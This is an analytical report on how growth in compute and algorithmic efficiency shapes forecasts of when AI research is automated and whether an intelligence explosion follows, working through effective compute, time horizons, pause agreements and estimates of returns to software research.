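Faster compute growth brings forward the date at which AI systems can do AI research. Better algorithms also bring it forward, so halving the growth of compute does not double the wait. Forecasters combine the two into a measure called effective compute. They assume that capability rises with effective compute and that AI research is automated at some level of capability. Nobody knows what that level is, and this uncertainty affects the forecast date more than any plausible change in chip production would.

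### From growth rates to a date

If training compute grows by a factor g each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, effective compute grows by a factor g × a. A threshold at N times today's effective compute is then

t = ln N / (ln g + ln a)

years away. The next table sets N at 1,000, purely as an illustration, and assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year (own arithmetic).

| Growth of training compute per year | Growth of effective compute per year | Years to the threshold |
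|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 15 times | 2.6 |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 times | 3.4 |
| 1.25 times | 3.75 times | 5.2 |
| None | 3 times | 6.3 |

The first row continues the recent trend in training compute. The second matches the growth of the world's new compute, which training runs will eventually have to follow. The wait is about ten months longer in the second row than in the first. The third row is a severe slowdown, and it doubles the wait.

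*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), similarly multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10 times a year. If those trends hold to the end of the decade, effective compute will grow about a thousandfold. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends continued, the same increase would take 4.6 years instead of 3 (own arithmetic).

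### Does effective compute predict capability?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) provides a check on the method. Epoch AI calculates it by combining many benchmarks into a single score for a model's capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.72-fold. That is about 4.5 points per doubling, so the thousandfold increase in the example would raise the ECI by about 45 points (own arithmetic). For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

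With training compute growing 5 times a year and algorithms improving 3 times, the formula predicts

6.5 × ln(5 × 3) = 17.6 points a year.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. With training compute growing only 2.5 times a year, the formula predicts a rise of 13.1 points a year, which is much closer to the observed rate (own arithmetic).

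One explanation is that training compute has grown more slowly than 5 times a year since 2024, though public data can't yet confirm this. A rise of 14 points implies that effective compute grew 8.6 times a year, so if algorithms contributed a factor of 3, training compute grew 2.9 times a year (own arithmetic). That is close to the 3.2-fold growth estimated above for OpenAI's research compute in 2025.

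The figure of 6.5 could also be too high. It comes from a regression of models' scores on their training compute, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Unless the regression allows for release dates, it attributes some of the effect of better algorithms to compute. In the extreme case, where the slope already includes all algorithmic progress, the formula should give 6.5 × ln 5, or 10.5 points a year (own arithmetic). It would then predict too little progress instead of too much.

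Reasoning models also complicate the comparison. They work through a problem at length before answering, so part of their advantage comes from inference compute, which the formula leaves out. Epoch AI gives a rate of only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, less than half of what the formula predicts even with training compute growing 2.5 times a year. The close match at that growth rate may therefore be partly luck.

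Estimates of algorithmic progress also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues list figures of 3 times a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole of training. Using the highest figure doesn't necessarily bring the forecast date of automated research closer. If the ECI is rising by 14 points a year, a gap of 45 points takes 3.2 years to close whichever figure is right. Faster algorithmic progress then means that each doubling of effective compute adds fewer points, so reaching the threshold takes more effective compute.

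The split between compute and algorithms does affect how much a compute slowdown would lengthen the wait. Suppose that training compute growth falls from 5x to 2.5x a year while algorithms keep improving at the same rate. If that rate is 3x a year, the 3.2-year wait becomes 4.3 years. If it is 10x a year, the wait becomes 3.9 years (own arithmetic).

### A forecast in which everything slows together

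Both calculations assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace whatever happens to chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) instead assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute. It forecasts the time horizon of AI models, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

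In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and E is experimental compute. The exponent λ measures how much more experimental compute speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues expect this adjustment to take months rather than years.

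They also assume that training and experiments take fixed shares of a company's research compute. Because time horizons have grown exponentially along with compute, they infer that a given percentage increase in effective compute always lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of research compute. If compute growth slows from 4x to 2x a year, compute takes twice as long to double, and so does the time horizon.

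Whitfill and colleagues find that OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If the two rates stay equal, the time horizon doubles every nine months when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and every 20 months when it grows 1.5-fold a year (own arithmetic).

A test of the model compared large and small versions from two language model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family the algorithms are nearly the same, so differences in time horizon should come from compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope relating time horizon to compute explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models. The evidence is limited because the test covered only two families and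 most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. It assumes that compute per dollar will keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute growth after 2030 will stay at its 2029–30 rate. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

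| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week time horizon, 50% success | About 2 years later |
| One-month time horizon, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month time horizon, 80% success | 7 years later |
| One-week time horizon, 50% success, if gains from compute level off | 7 years later |

The unslowed trend they use as a baseline already looks cautious. It doubles every seven months and reaches a one-month horizon in 2029. It would therefore pass 40 hours, about a quarter of a working month, some 14 months earlier, in late 2027 or 2028 (own arithmetic). But Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, documented in April 2026, beat human researchers at a horizon of 40 hours. The comparison is loose, because that result seems to come from optimisation problems, where it is easy to check whether an answer is better, and models still did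 badly at complex debugging.

A fast start is compatible with the slowdown forecast, since the two compute paths hardly differ before 2028. A more serious weakness is that the model treats compute as the only input to better algorithms and leaves out researchers, human or AI. When Whitfill and colleagues added human staff, with numbers growing by a factor of 1.6 a year, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But they did not add AI researchers, whose numbers could grow much faster. They say their model holds only until AI progress can sustain its own acceleration without more compute, if it ever can.

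### Why better algorithms may need bigger computers

Even if experiments cost nothing, algorithmic progress could still depend on compute, because some algorithms save a larger proportion of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Those improvements accounted for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that other improvements in the literature added less than another factor of 10, which leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

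Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the compute available in 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data, both of which become more valuable as compute grows.

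Part of the apparently steady progress from new ideas may therefore come from old ideas that help more as training runs grow. That part would stop if runs stopped growing. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. But the direction of the effect is a good reason to doubt the lower rows of the first table.

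Citing this work, Cunningham and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the scale of the leading models. If progress fell to 1.5 times a year when training compute growth fell to 1.25 times a year, the thousandfold threshold would be 11 years away instead of 5.2 (own arithmetic). That is probably too pessimistic, because a leading developer would still train at a far larger scale than that of the small models behind the 1.5 figure.

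In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. With compute fixed, capability then stops at T², however good the algorithms become. Automating research could not get past this limit without more chips.

They also suggest why the past may exaggerate this dependence. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size. Nobody has seen how productive that search would be, because training compute has grown throughout the period these studies cover.

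### Why the next few years matter most

A slowdown in compute growth after 2027 would barely delay a threshold that AI is about to reach, but it could delay a distant one by many years. Whitfill and colleagues also find that harder milestones are delayed more, because a larger share of the remaining progress has to happen during the slowdown.

The next table illustrates this with training compute that grows 5x a year for two years and 1.75x a year afterwards. The second rate is in the middle of the range given above for the years after the leading companies' shares stop rising. In the third column, algorithms keep improving 3x a year. In the fourth, their improvement slows proportionally with compute growth, to about 1.5x a year. All figures are this report's own calculations.

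| Effective compute needed, compared with today | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Compute and algorithms slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 3.4 years | 4.3 years | 6.0 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.1 years | 7.1 years | 10.9 years |

AI research is more likely to be automated in years when effective compute grows faster. Suppose the threshold for automating it is equally likely to lie anywhere within the next six tenfold increases in effective compute. The chance of crossing it in a given year then depends on how much effective compute grows that year. At today's assumed growth of 15 times a year, effective compute goes through 1.18 tenfold increases annually, so the chance is about 20% in each of the first two years. After the slowdown, it drops to 12% a year, or to 7% if algorithmic progress slows as well (own arithmetic).

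These percentages depend heavily on the assumption about where the threshold lies. A forecaster who is confident that it lies at least a million times above today's effective compute should not expect automated research in the first two years. But for a forecaster who is very unsure where it lies, fast compute growth concentrates the probability in the years before growth slows. If automated research hasn't arrived by about 2030, the wait could be long, unless partly automated research has by then begun to speed up algorithmic progress enough to make up for slower compute growth.

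### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts later since AI 2027, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models did. A large part of the change is because the group expects less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Its lower projection of AI compute for 2030 also points towards later dates.

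METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes Thomas Kwa's simplified version of that model, with 8 parameters instead of 33. In its median forecast, more than 99% of AI research and development is automated by late 2032, and Kwa calls its assumptions deliberately conservative. The model projects that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though it excludes full automation and AI systems with their own sense of which research is worth doing.

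Kwa's forecast assumes that compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at current rates. If compute growth slows between 2028 and 2030, the forecast overestimates it for the last few years before 2032. Correcting this would move the forecast date later, other things being equal.

Other assumptions matter more, though. METR reports that the date is most sensitive to how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly automation spreads as effective compute rises. The remaining parameters have modest effects. In the same note, METR criticises the AI Futures Model for depending too heavily on one parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before. Changing that parameter can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. By comparison, the dates in the first table above vary by less than four years across the whole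 range from 5-fold growth in training compute to no growth.

Some forecasters expect AI research to be automated before a slowdown in compute growth could make much difference. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help. On the compute paths described above, most of the growth needed by then would come from chips that companies have already ordered.

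Sceptics can accept the recent trend but still expect a long wait because they doubt it can continue. Cunningham and colleagues cite a forthcoming paper by the economist Basil Halperin, one of their co-authors, which argues that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding larger AI research budgets. They also cite a METR survey from August 2025 that asked whether the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (a person with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%. These answers imply that most respondents did not expect automated research to speed up AI progress that much by 2029, though it could still arrive by then.

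Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue without major obstacles until at least the end of the decade, but say current methods might equally reach their natural limits by then.

### Pausing research while chips accumulate

Compute growth also affects how long a pause would delay the automation of AI research. If developers stop improving their models but keep installing chips, they restart with more compute and make up some of the lost time. Gan (2026) calculates this effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a study of agreements between rival countries to pause AI development.

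Li Gan, an economist, assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a developer needs four times as many chips to work twice as fast. If compute grows by a factor c each year, research speed then grows by a factor s = √c. Consider a stage of research that would take one year without a pause. After a one-year pause, the developer restarts s times as fast as it would have begun, but still has the same amount of research to do. The stage then takes τ years, where

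s × (s^τ − 1) = s − 1, which gives τ = ln(2 − 1/s) / ln s.

The stage ends 1 + τ years after the pause began, instead of one year after, so the delay is also τ. Gan's calculation uses compute growth of 4 times a year. I calculated the other rows by applying the same formula to other rates.

| Growth of compute per year | Delay from a 12-month pause |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| 1.5 times | 10.0 months |
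| 2.5 times | 8.2 months |
| 4 times | 7.0 months |

If compute keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year during a 12-month pause in AI research, a stage of research that would have taken 12 months is delayed by about a third less than the length of the pause. A stage that would have taken 18 months is delayed by only 6.7 months, because there is more time to catch up. If the pause lasts 24 months, the 12-month stage ends 17.5 months late (own arithmetic).

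The square root is an assumption. If research speed rose in proportion to compute, with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a 12-month pause before a 12-month stage would delay the end of that stage by only 6.2 months. If speed rose only with the fourth root of compute, the delay would be 9.8 months (own arithmetic).

The faster restart could be dangerous. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes, the AI Futures Project worries about chips that sit idle while countries keep to such an agreement, because AI could then advance very quickly when it expires. But in Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause just after AI has automated coding slightly lowers the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it, because the developer waits with a fairly safe model and then spends less time at each of the more dangerous levels. This assumes that moving twice as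 fast is at most twice as dangerous. A late pause raises the risk instead, because the model that everyone keeps running is already dangerous.

Accumulating chips also make an agreement to pause harder to keep. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it secretly broke the agreement on the first day. If it waited a year to break the agreement, it would need only 8.6 months, and if it waited two years, 5.7, so the leader would have less time to notice and respond. Under the paper's illustrative payoffs and monitoring costs, both countries gain from the agreement until month 18.9. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, they would gain only until month 10.9.

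Gan's calculations assume that a pause wouldn't change how fast compute grows. But a pause might slow that growth, because investors would have less reason to pay for new chips while models weren't improving. Some spending might continue in order to serve customers with existing models. If chip purchases stopped during the pause, developers would restart with the compute they had at the beginning, and a 12-month pause would delay the end of the stage by the full 12 months.

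## Once AI does the research, how much does progress depend on more compute?

The answer depends mostly on the returns to software research, a number called r. If r is below 1, AI progress settles at a pace set by the growth of compute, and fades if that growth stops. If r is above 1, progress could keep speeding up on a fixed stock of chips, though extra chips would still bring the acceleration forward by years. Some published estimates of r are below 1 and others are above it.

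### How many researchers could the chips run?

The number of AI researchers a company can run at once is the inference compute it sets aside for research, divided by the compute each one needs. In Dean's forecast for AI 2027, the leading company averages 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027 and uses 6% of them, or about 1 million, to run AI researchers. It doesn't use more because extra researchers would lack the compute to test their ideas. The forecast's main result is that the company can run about 1 million AI researchers, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human, or 500 words a second.

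Memory limits this number more than arithmetic does. To produce each copy's next token, a chip has to read the whole model from memory, plus the data stored for each copy about the text it has processed so far. Dean imagines a chip built for this purpose, with 17.8 terabytes of memory that can be read at 720 terabytes a second. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes. After a reserve for other uses, 11 terabytes are left, enough to store the data for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens each. The chip reads these 16 terabytes each time it produces one token for every copy, so each copy gets 45 tokens a second. A thousand such chips would run 440,000 copies.

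The company could also spread the model over groups of ten chips and run only ten copies on each group. A thousand chips would run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy would be 30 times as fast, but the fleet's total output would fall by a factor of 15 (own arithmetic). Dean guesses that the company would choose a setup between these two.

His detailed table has 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens a second. If a human thinks at about 10 tokens a second, those copies equal 26 million researchers working at human speed, compared with 50 million in the headline version (own arithmetic). Both versions depend on a chip that nobody had built and on a model that shrinks to a fifth of its size during 2027 while becoming far more capable.

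The order of magnitude is still plausible. Epoch AI's estimates for the open model Kimi K2.6 imply that 1 million H100e could have produced about 60 million tokens a second on long requests at the end of 2025, and 2.5 billion on short ones. Dean's table implies about 260 million (own arithmetic). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that one leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. This assumes that AI systems with an expert's research skills would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

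A million AI copies might not achieve as much as a million people. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Interviews with human contributors suggested that their work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up and that its returns diminished much less. The evidence is weak because the agents' results come from a single run, but it suggests that extra copies can run out of useful things to do.

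For a given model, the number of copies grows as fast as the compute that runs them. Compute growth therefore increases the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of human ones. If that compute grows 2.5 times a year, the number of AI researchers would grow about a hundredfold in five years (own arithmetic). Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

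### The standard model

Most forecasts of what happens next adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Call software efficiency A, meaning the amount of research that AI systems can do with a given amount of compute. Its growth rate depends on research effort R and on how much has already been discovered:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace. As before, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, effort is the compute they run on multiplied by their efficiency:

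R = A × K.

Putting this into the first formula gives a growth rate proportional to K^λ × A^(λ−β). The growth rate stays constant only if the growth of K and the growth of A cancel out:

λ × g_K = (β − λ) × g_A.

With r = λ/β, this becomes

g_A = r × g_K / (1 − r).

Here g_K and g_A are growth rates in natural logarithms, so growth of 2.5 times a year counts as ln 2.5, or 0.92.

The formula adds up successive rounds of software improvement. Suppose compute doubles. The extra research effort eventually yields r doublings of software efficiency. Better software makes every AI researcher more productive, which yields another r² doublings, then r³, and so on. If r is below 1, the rounds get smaller and add up to r/(1 − r) doublings. Each doubling of compute therefore leads to one doubling of software efficiency when r is 0.5, and four when r is 0.8.

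If r is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the last, so the sum has no limit and no steady rate exists. If r is exactly 1, software progress is constant when compute is fixed and accelerates when compute grows. If r is above 1, software progress accelerates even when compute is fixed.

The next table shows yearly factors calculated for this report from the formula. Growth of 1.75 times a year matches the slowdown example in the previous section.

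| Growth of compute per year | Software growth per year, r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 39 times | About 3,800 times |
| 1.75 times | 1.75 times | 9.4 times | About 150 times |
| 1.25 times | 1.25 times | 2.4 times | 7.5 times |
| None | Dwindles | Dwindles | Dwindles |

If r is 0.8, fast compute growth leads to what most people would call an explosion, while slow compute growth leads to software progress at roughly the pace of recent years. Compute growth matters more as r approaches 1, where a small error in r also changes the result most.

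The table shows long-run limits, and the economy might not stay on this path long enough to reach them. Suppose software improves 3-fold a year when AI takes over the research, λ is 0.5, r is 0.8 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Software then improves 3.6-fold in the first year and about 160-fold over the first three years, compared with 60,000-fold over three years at the long-run rate (own arithmetic). The model also leaves out compute for experiments and any hard ceiling on efficiency, and both omissions make its results too high.

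Progress can also dwindle slowly. After five years with the same starting pace and no growth in compute, software would still be improving by a factor of 1.9 a year if r is 0.8, and by a factor of 1.3 a year if r is 0.5 (own arithmetic).

### If r is above 1

Compute growth still matters when r is above 1. The next table shows how long it takes for software progress to become ten times as fast as today, so that a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. It assumes a starting pace of 3 times a year and no duplicated work (λ = 1). If λ is 0.5, all the times double (own arithmetic).

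| r | Compute fixed | Compute growing 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Never | Never |
| 1 | Never | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |

Chan and colleagues estimate that the tenfold speed-up would take about a year and a half if r is between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slows progress. At the lower end of that range, the table gives the same figure only if compute keeps growing. All the times would be shorter if research started at a faster pace, which could well happen because replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers should itself speed up research.

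In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) has two reservations about models like this. First, they describe an explosion of efficiency, which yields ever more AI labour of the same kind, rather than an explosion of intelligence. He thinks they may therefore understate what could happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Second, the models may overstate growth. When r is above 1, efficiency becomes infinite at a finite date in the equations, which requires each cycle of the feedback loop to take less time than the last. If a cycle has a minimum duration, growth can be extremely fast but never infinite.

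Training runs are the obvious candidate for that minimum, since they can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At ten times today's pace, software would improve about 16-fold in three months (own arithmetic), so a model would be badly out of date by the time its training finished. Developers could partly get around this by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much this would help.

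Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. In the standard model, for example, if r is exactly 1 and compute grows exponentially, the growth rate of software efficiency itself grows exponentially, but efficiency stays finite at every date.

### What is the value of r?

Economists estimate r from historical data. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

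Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists the main published estimates.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Efficiency doubling times in several fields, compared with growth in research inputs | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
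| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, and the two from computer vision agree well. But all the ranges extend below 1 except those for language models and those of Eth and Davidson. The chess estimate alone allows very different outcomes. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, its lower end implies long-run software growth of 2.8 times a year, while its upper end implies no steady growth rate (own arithmetic).

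Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models, from 1.5 to 10 times a year, don't narrow the range of r much. If research effort has tripled every year, these estimates imply an r between 0.4 and 2.1 (own arithmetic).

Some of the best algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the efficiency gains counted as research progress may have come from scale. If so, r would be lower in a world with fixed compute. Better data on past growth wouldn't solve this problem.

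### Measuring the loop in today's models

The standard model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues treat that link as something to measure. In their condition, AI progress accelerates without more compute or more people if

return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The first corresponds to r and is set at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. The third is 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute grows 2.72-fold. The second term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

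A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, which raises the ECI by 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points make it about 1% more productive, which matches the increase that started the loop. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this measure Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

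Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at roughly 9%. They assume that AI barely helped engineers in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent. By April 2026, staff surveyed for the document that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is 9% per point, compounded.

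At 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.56. Progress would still depend on growth in staff and compute, but feedback from better AI would eventually multiply the effect of that growth by about 2.3 (own arithmetic).

Each of the inputs is weak:

- **The speed-up.** Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also a self-reported gain on human tasks, and labour is only one input to research. A twofold gain would mean 4% a point. Reaching 15% would have taken a ninefold gain (own arithmetic).
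- **The return to research.** The estimate that algorithms improve 3 times a year dates from 2024. If they improve 10 times a year, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If they improve 2.5 times a year, it rises to 18% (own arithmetic).
- **Research effort.** The companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research.
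- **The response of capability.** The 6.5 may be too high, and it applies to better algorithms only if they raise capability in the same way as more compute does.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, so the current value could be higher. Cunningham and colleagues expect it is rising. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 could not do research.

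Their second estimate of the same term is much lower. If a company divides its research budget sensibly, the effect of more AI labour on research should match the share of the budget spent on that labour. Multiplying that share by the value of better models relative to more copies gives how strongly research responds to capability. Studies from 2023 put this relative value at 0.15 to 0.3. On those figures, AI agents would have to account for between half and all of a company's research spending before each ECI point added 15% to research (own arithmetic). The 2023 studies predate today's agents, so this estimate deserves less weight than the first, but it is a reason to doubt that the loop is close to sustaining itself.

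### More copies and more skills

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He separates improvements in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in efficiency, how much work a chip does on those tasks.

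In his model, an intelligence explosion with fixed compute and fixed human staff requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI systems finish their own tasks faster, but progress is limited by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less.

Each kind of improvement has its own r. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates, including one based on the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and finds that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The number of staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of staff growth gives an r of 1.07.

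Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work people still do. He attributes 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software and gets a return of 3.45.

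Both values are above 1, but the one for efficiency is only just above it. He got the results below when he drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges.

| Result with fixed compute | Share of 200,000 draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress explodes | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

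Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't a probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence and his model leaves out compute for experiments. He is more confident that efficiency is the weaker of the two conditions, which it was in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

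Even the 1.07 return on efficiency depends on how research effort is measured. Tadepalli counts only staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also count compute and assume that effort triples each year. With their figure, the return falls to 0.84 (own arithmetic), and the model no longer produces an intelligence explosion.

Growing compute would help make up for a shortfall in efficiency, the condition most likely to fail. More chips add AI labour just as better efficiency does, so in the 37% of draws where only efficiency falls short, progress need not fade. It would instead settle at the rate given by the standard model's formula, which is over 100 times a year if the return is 0.84 and compute grows 2.5 times a year (own arithmetic, extending Tadepalli's model). More chips would help much less in the 7% of draws where only capability falls short, because the work left to people limits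 the pace of progress.

This also weakens Tadepalli's suggestion that a government could rule out an explosion by capping efficiency progress. At his central estimate, the cap would need to lower the return on efficiency by only about 6%. That works in his model because compute is fixed. If compute kept growing, a return just below 1 would still allow extremely fast progress.

The model also leaves out the possibility that AI automates all research, and an AI that chose research directions better than any human would count only as more efficient at that task.

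### What if efficiency stops improving?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a calmer conclusion from similar equations. His economy eventually automates all essential work, including science. Technology then grows at

g_K / β,

with g_K and β as in the standard model. If compute grows steadily, so does technology, even with a shrinking population. An explosion would need an exploding supply of compute.

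The difference comes from Restrepo's assumption that the compute needed to do each kind of work falls to a fixed floor and stays there. Better technology then makes the economy more productive, but it doesn't let a chip do more research. That removes every round of feedback after the first, and with it the division by 1 − r. With r at 0.8 and compute growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, technology would improve by a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with 39 in the standard model (own arithmetic, with λ at 1).

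His assumption is reasonable for the long run, because every task must require some minimum amount of computation. It is little help in predicting the first few years after automation, because nobody knows how far today's AI systems are from that minimum. If they could become 1,000 times as efficient, a software explosion could deliver that gain first, and progress would depend on chips afterwards. That gain would add as many AI researchers as seven and a half years of compute growth at 2.5 times a year (own arithmetic).

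### How much has AI sped up research so far?

The companies' own figures are striking, but they measure different things.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Productivity that technical workers report in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Productivity that Anthropic staff report with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | About 8 times |
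| Share of Anthropic's approved code that AI wrote, January 2025 to May 2026 | From low single digits to over 80% |
| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI did with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | From 1% to 26% |

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study that found AI had slowed experienced programmers down. Lines of code are easier to count, but eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress, especially if AI writes longer programs than people do or if experiments take most of the time.

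The last row is the most useful because it covers research work as a whole. Anthropic divided its model development into 378 categories and weighted them by the staff time they take. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's model gives a higher limit of 2.2 times, however many chips the AI systems use (own arithmetic), because it assumes that extra work on the automated tasks can partly make up for less on the others. AI also helps people with the other 74%, so the true speed-up could be higher. But on these figures a sustained doubling of Anthropic's research speed would be near the top of the plausible range, and a quadrupling looks unlikely.

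The pace of AI progress doesn't settle the matter. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they add about 7 points a year to the best ECI score, so doubling their pace would raise the recent rate from 14 points a year to 21 (own arithmetic). That increase should be visible if the doubling had lasted since 2024, but might not be if it began in the spring or summer of 2026.

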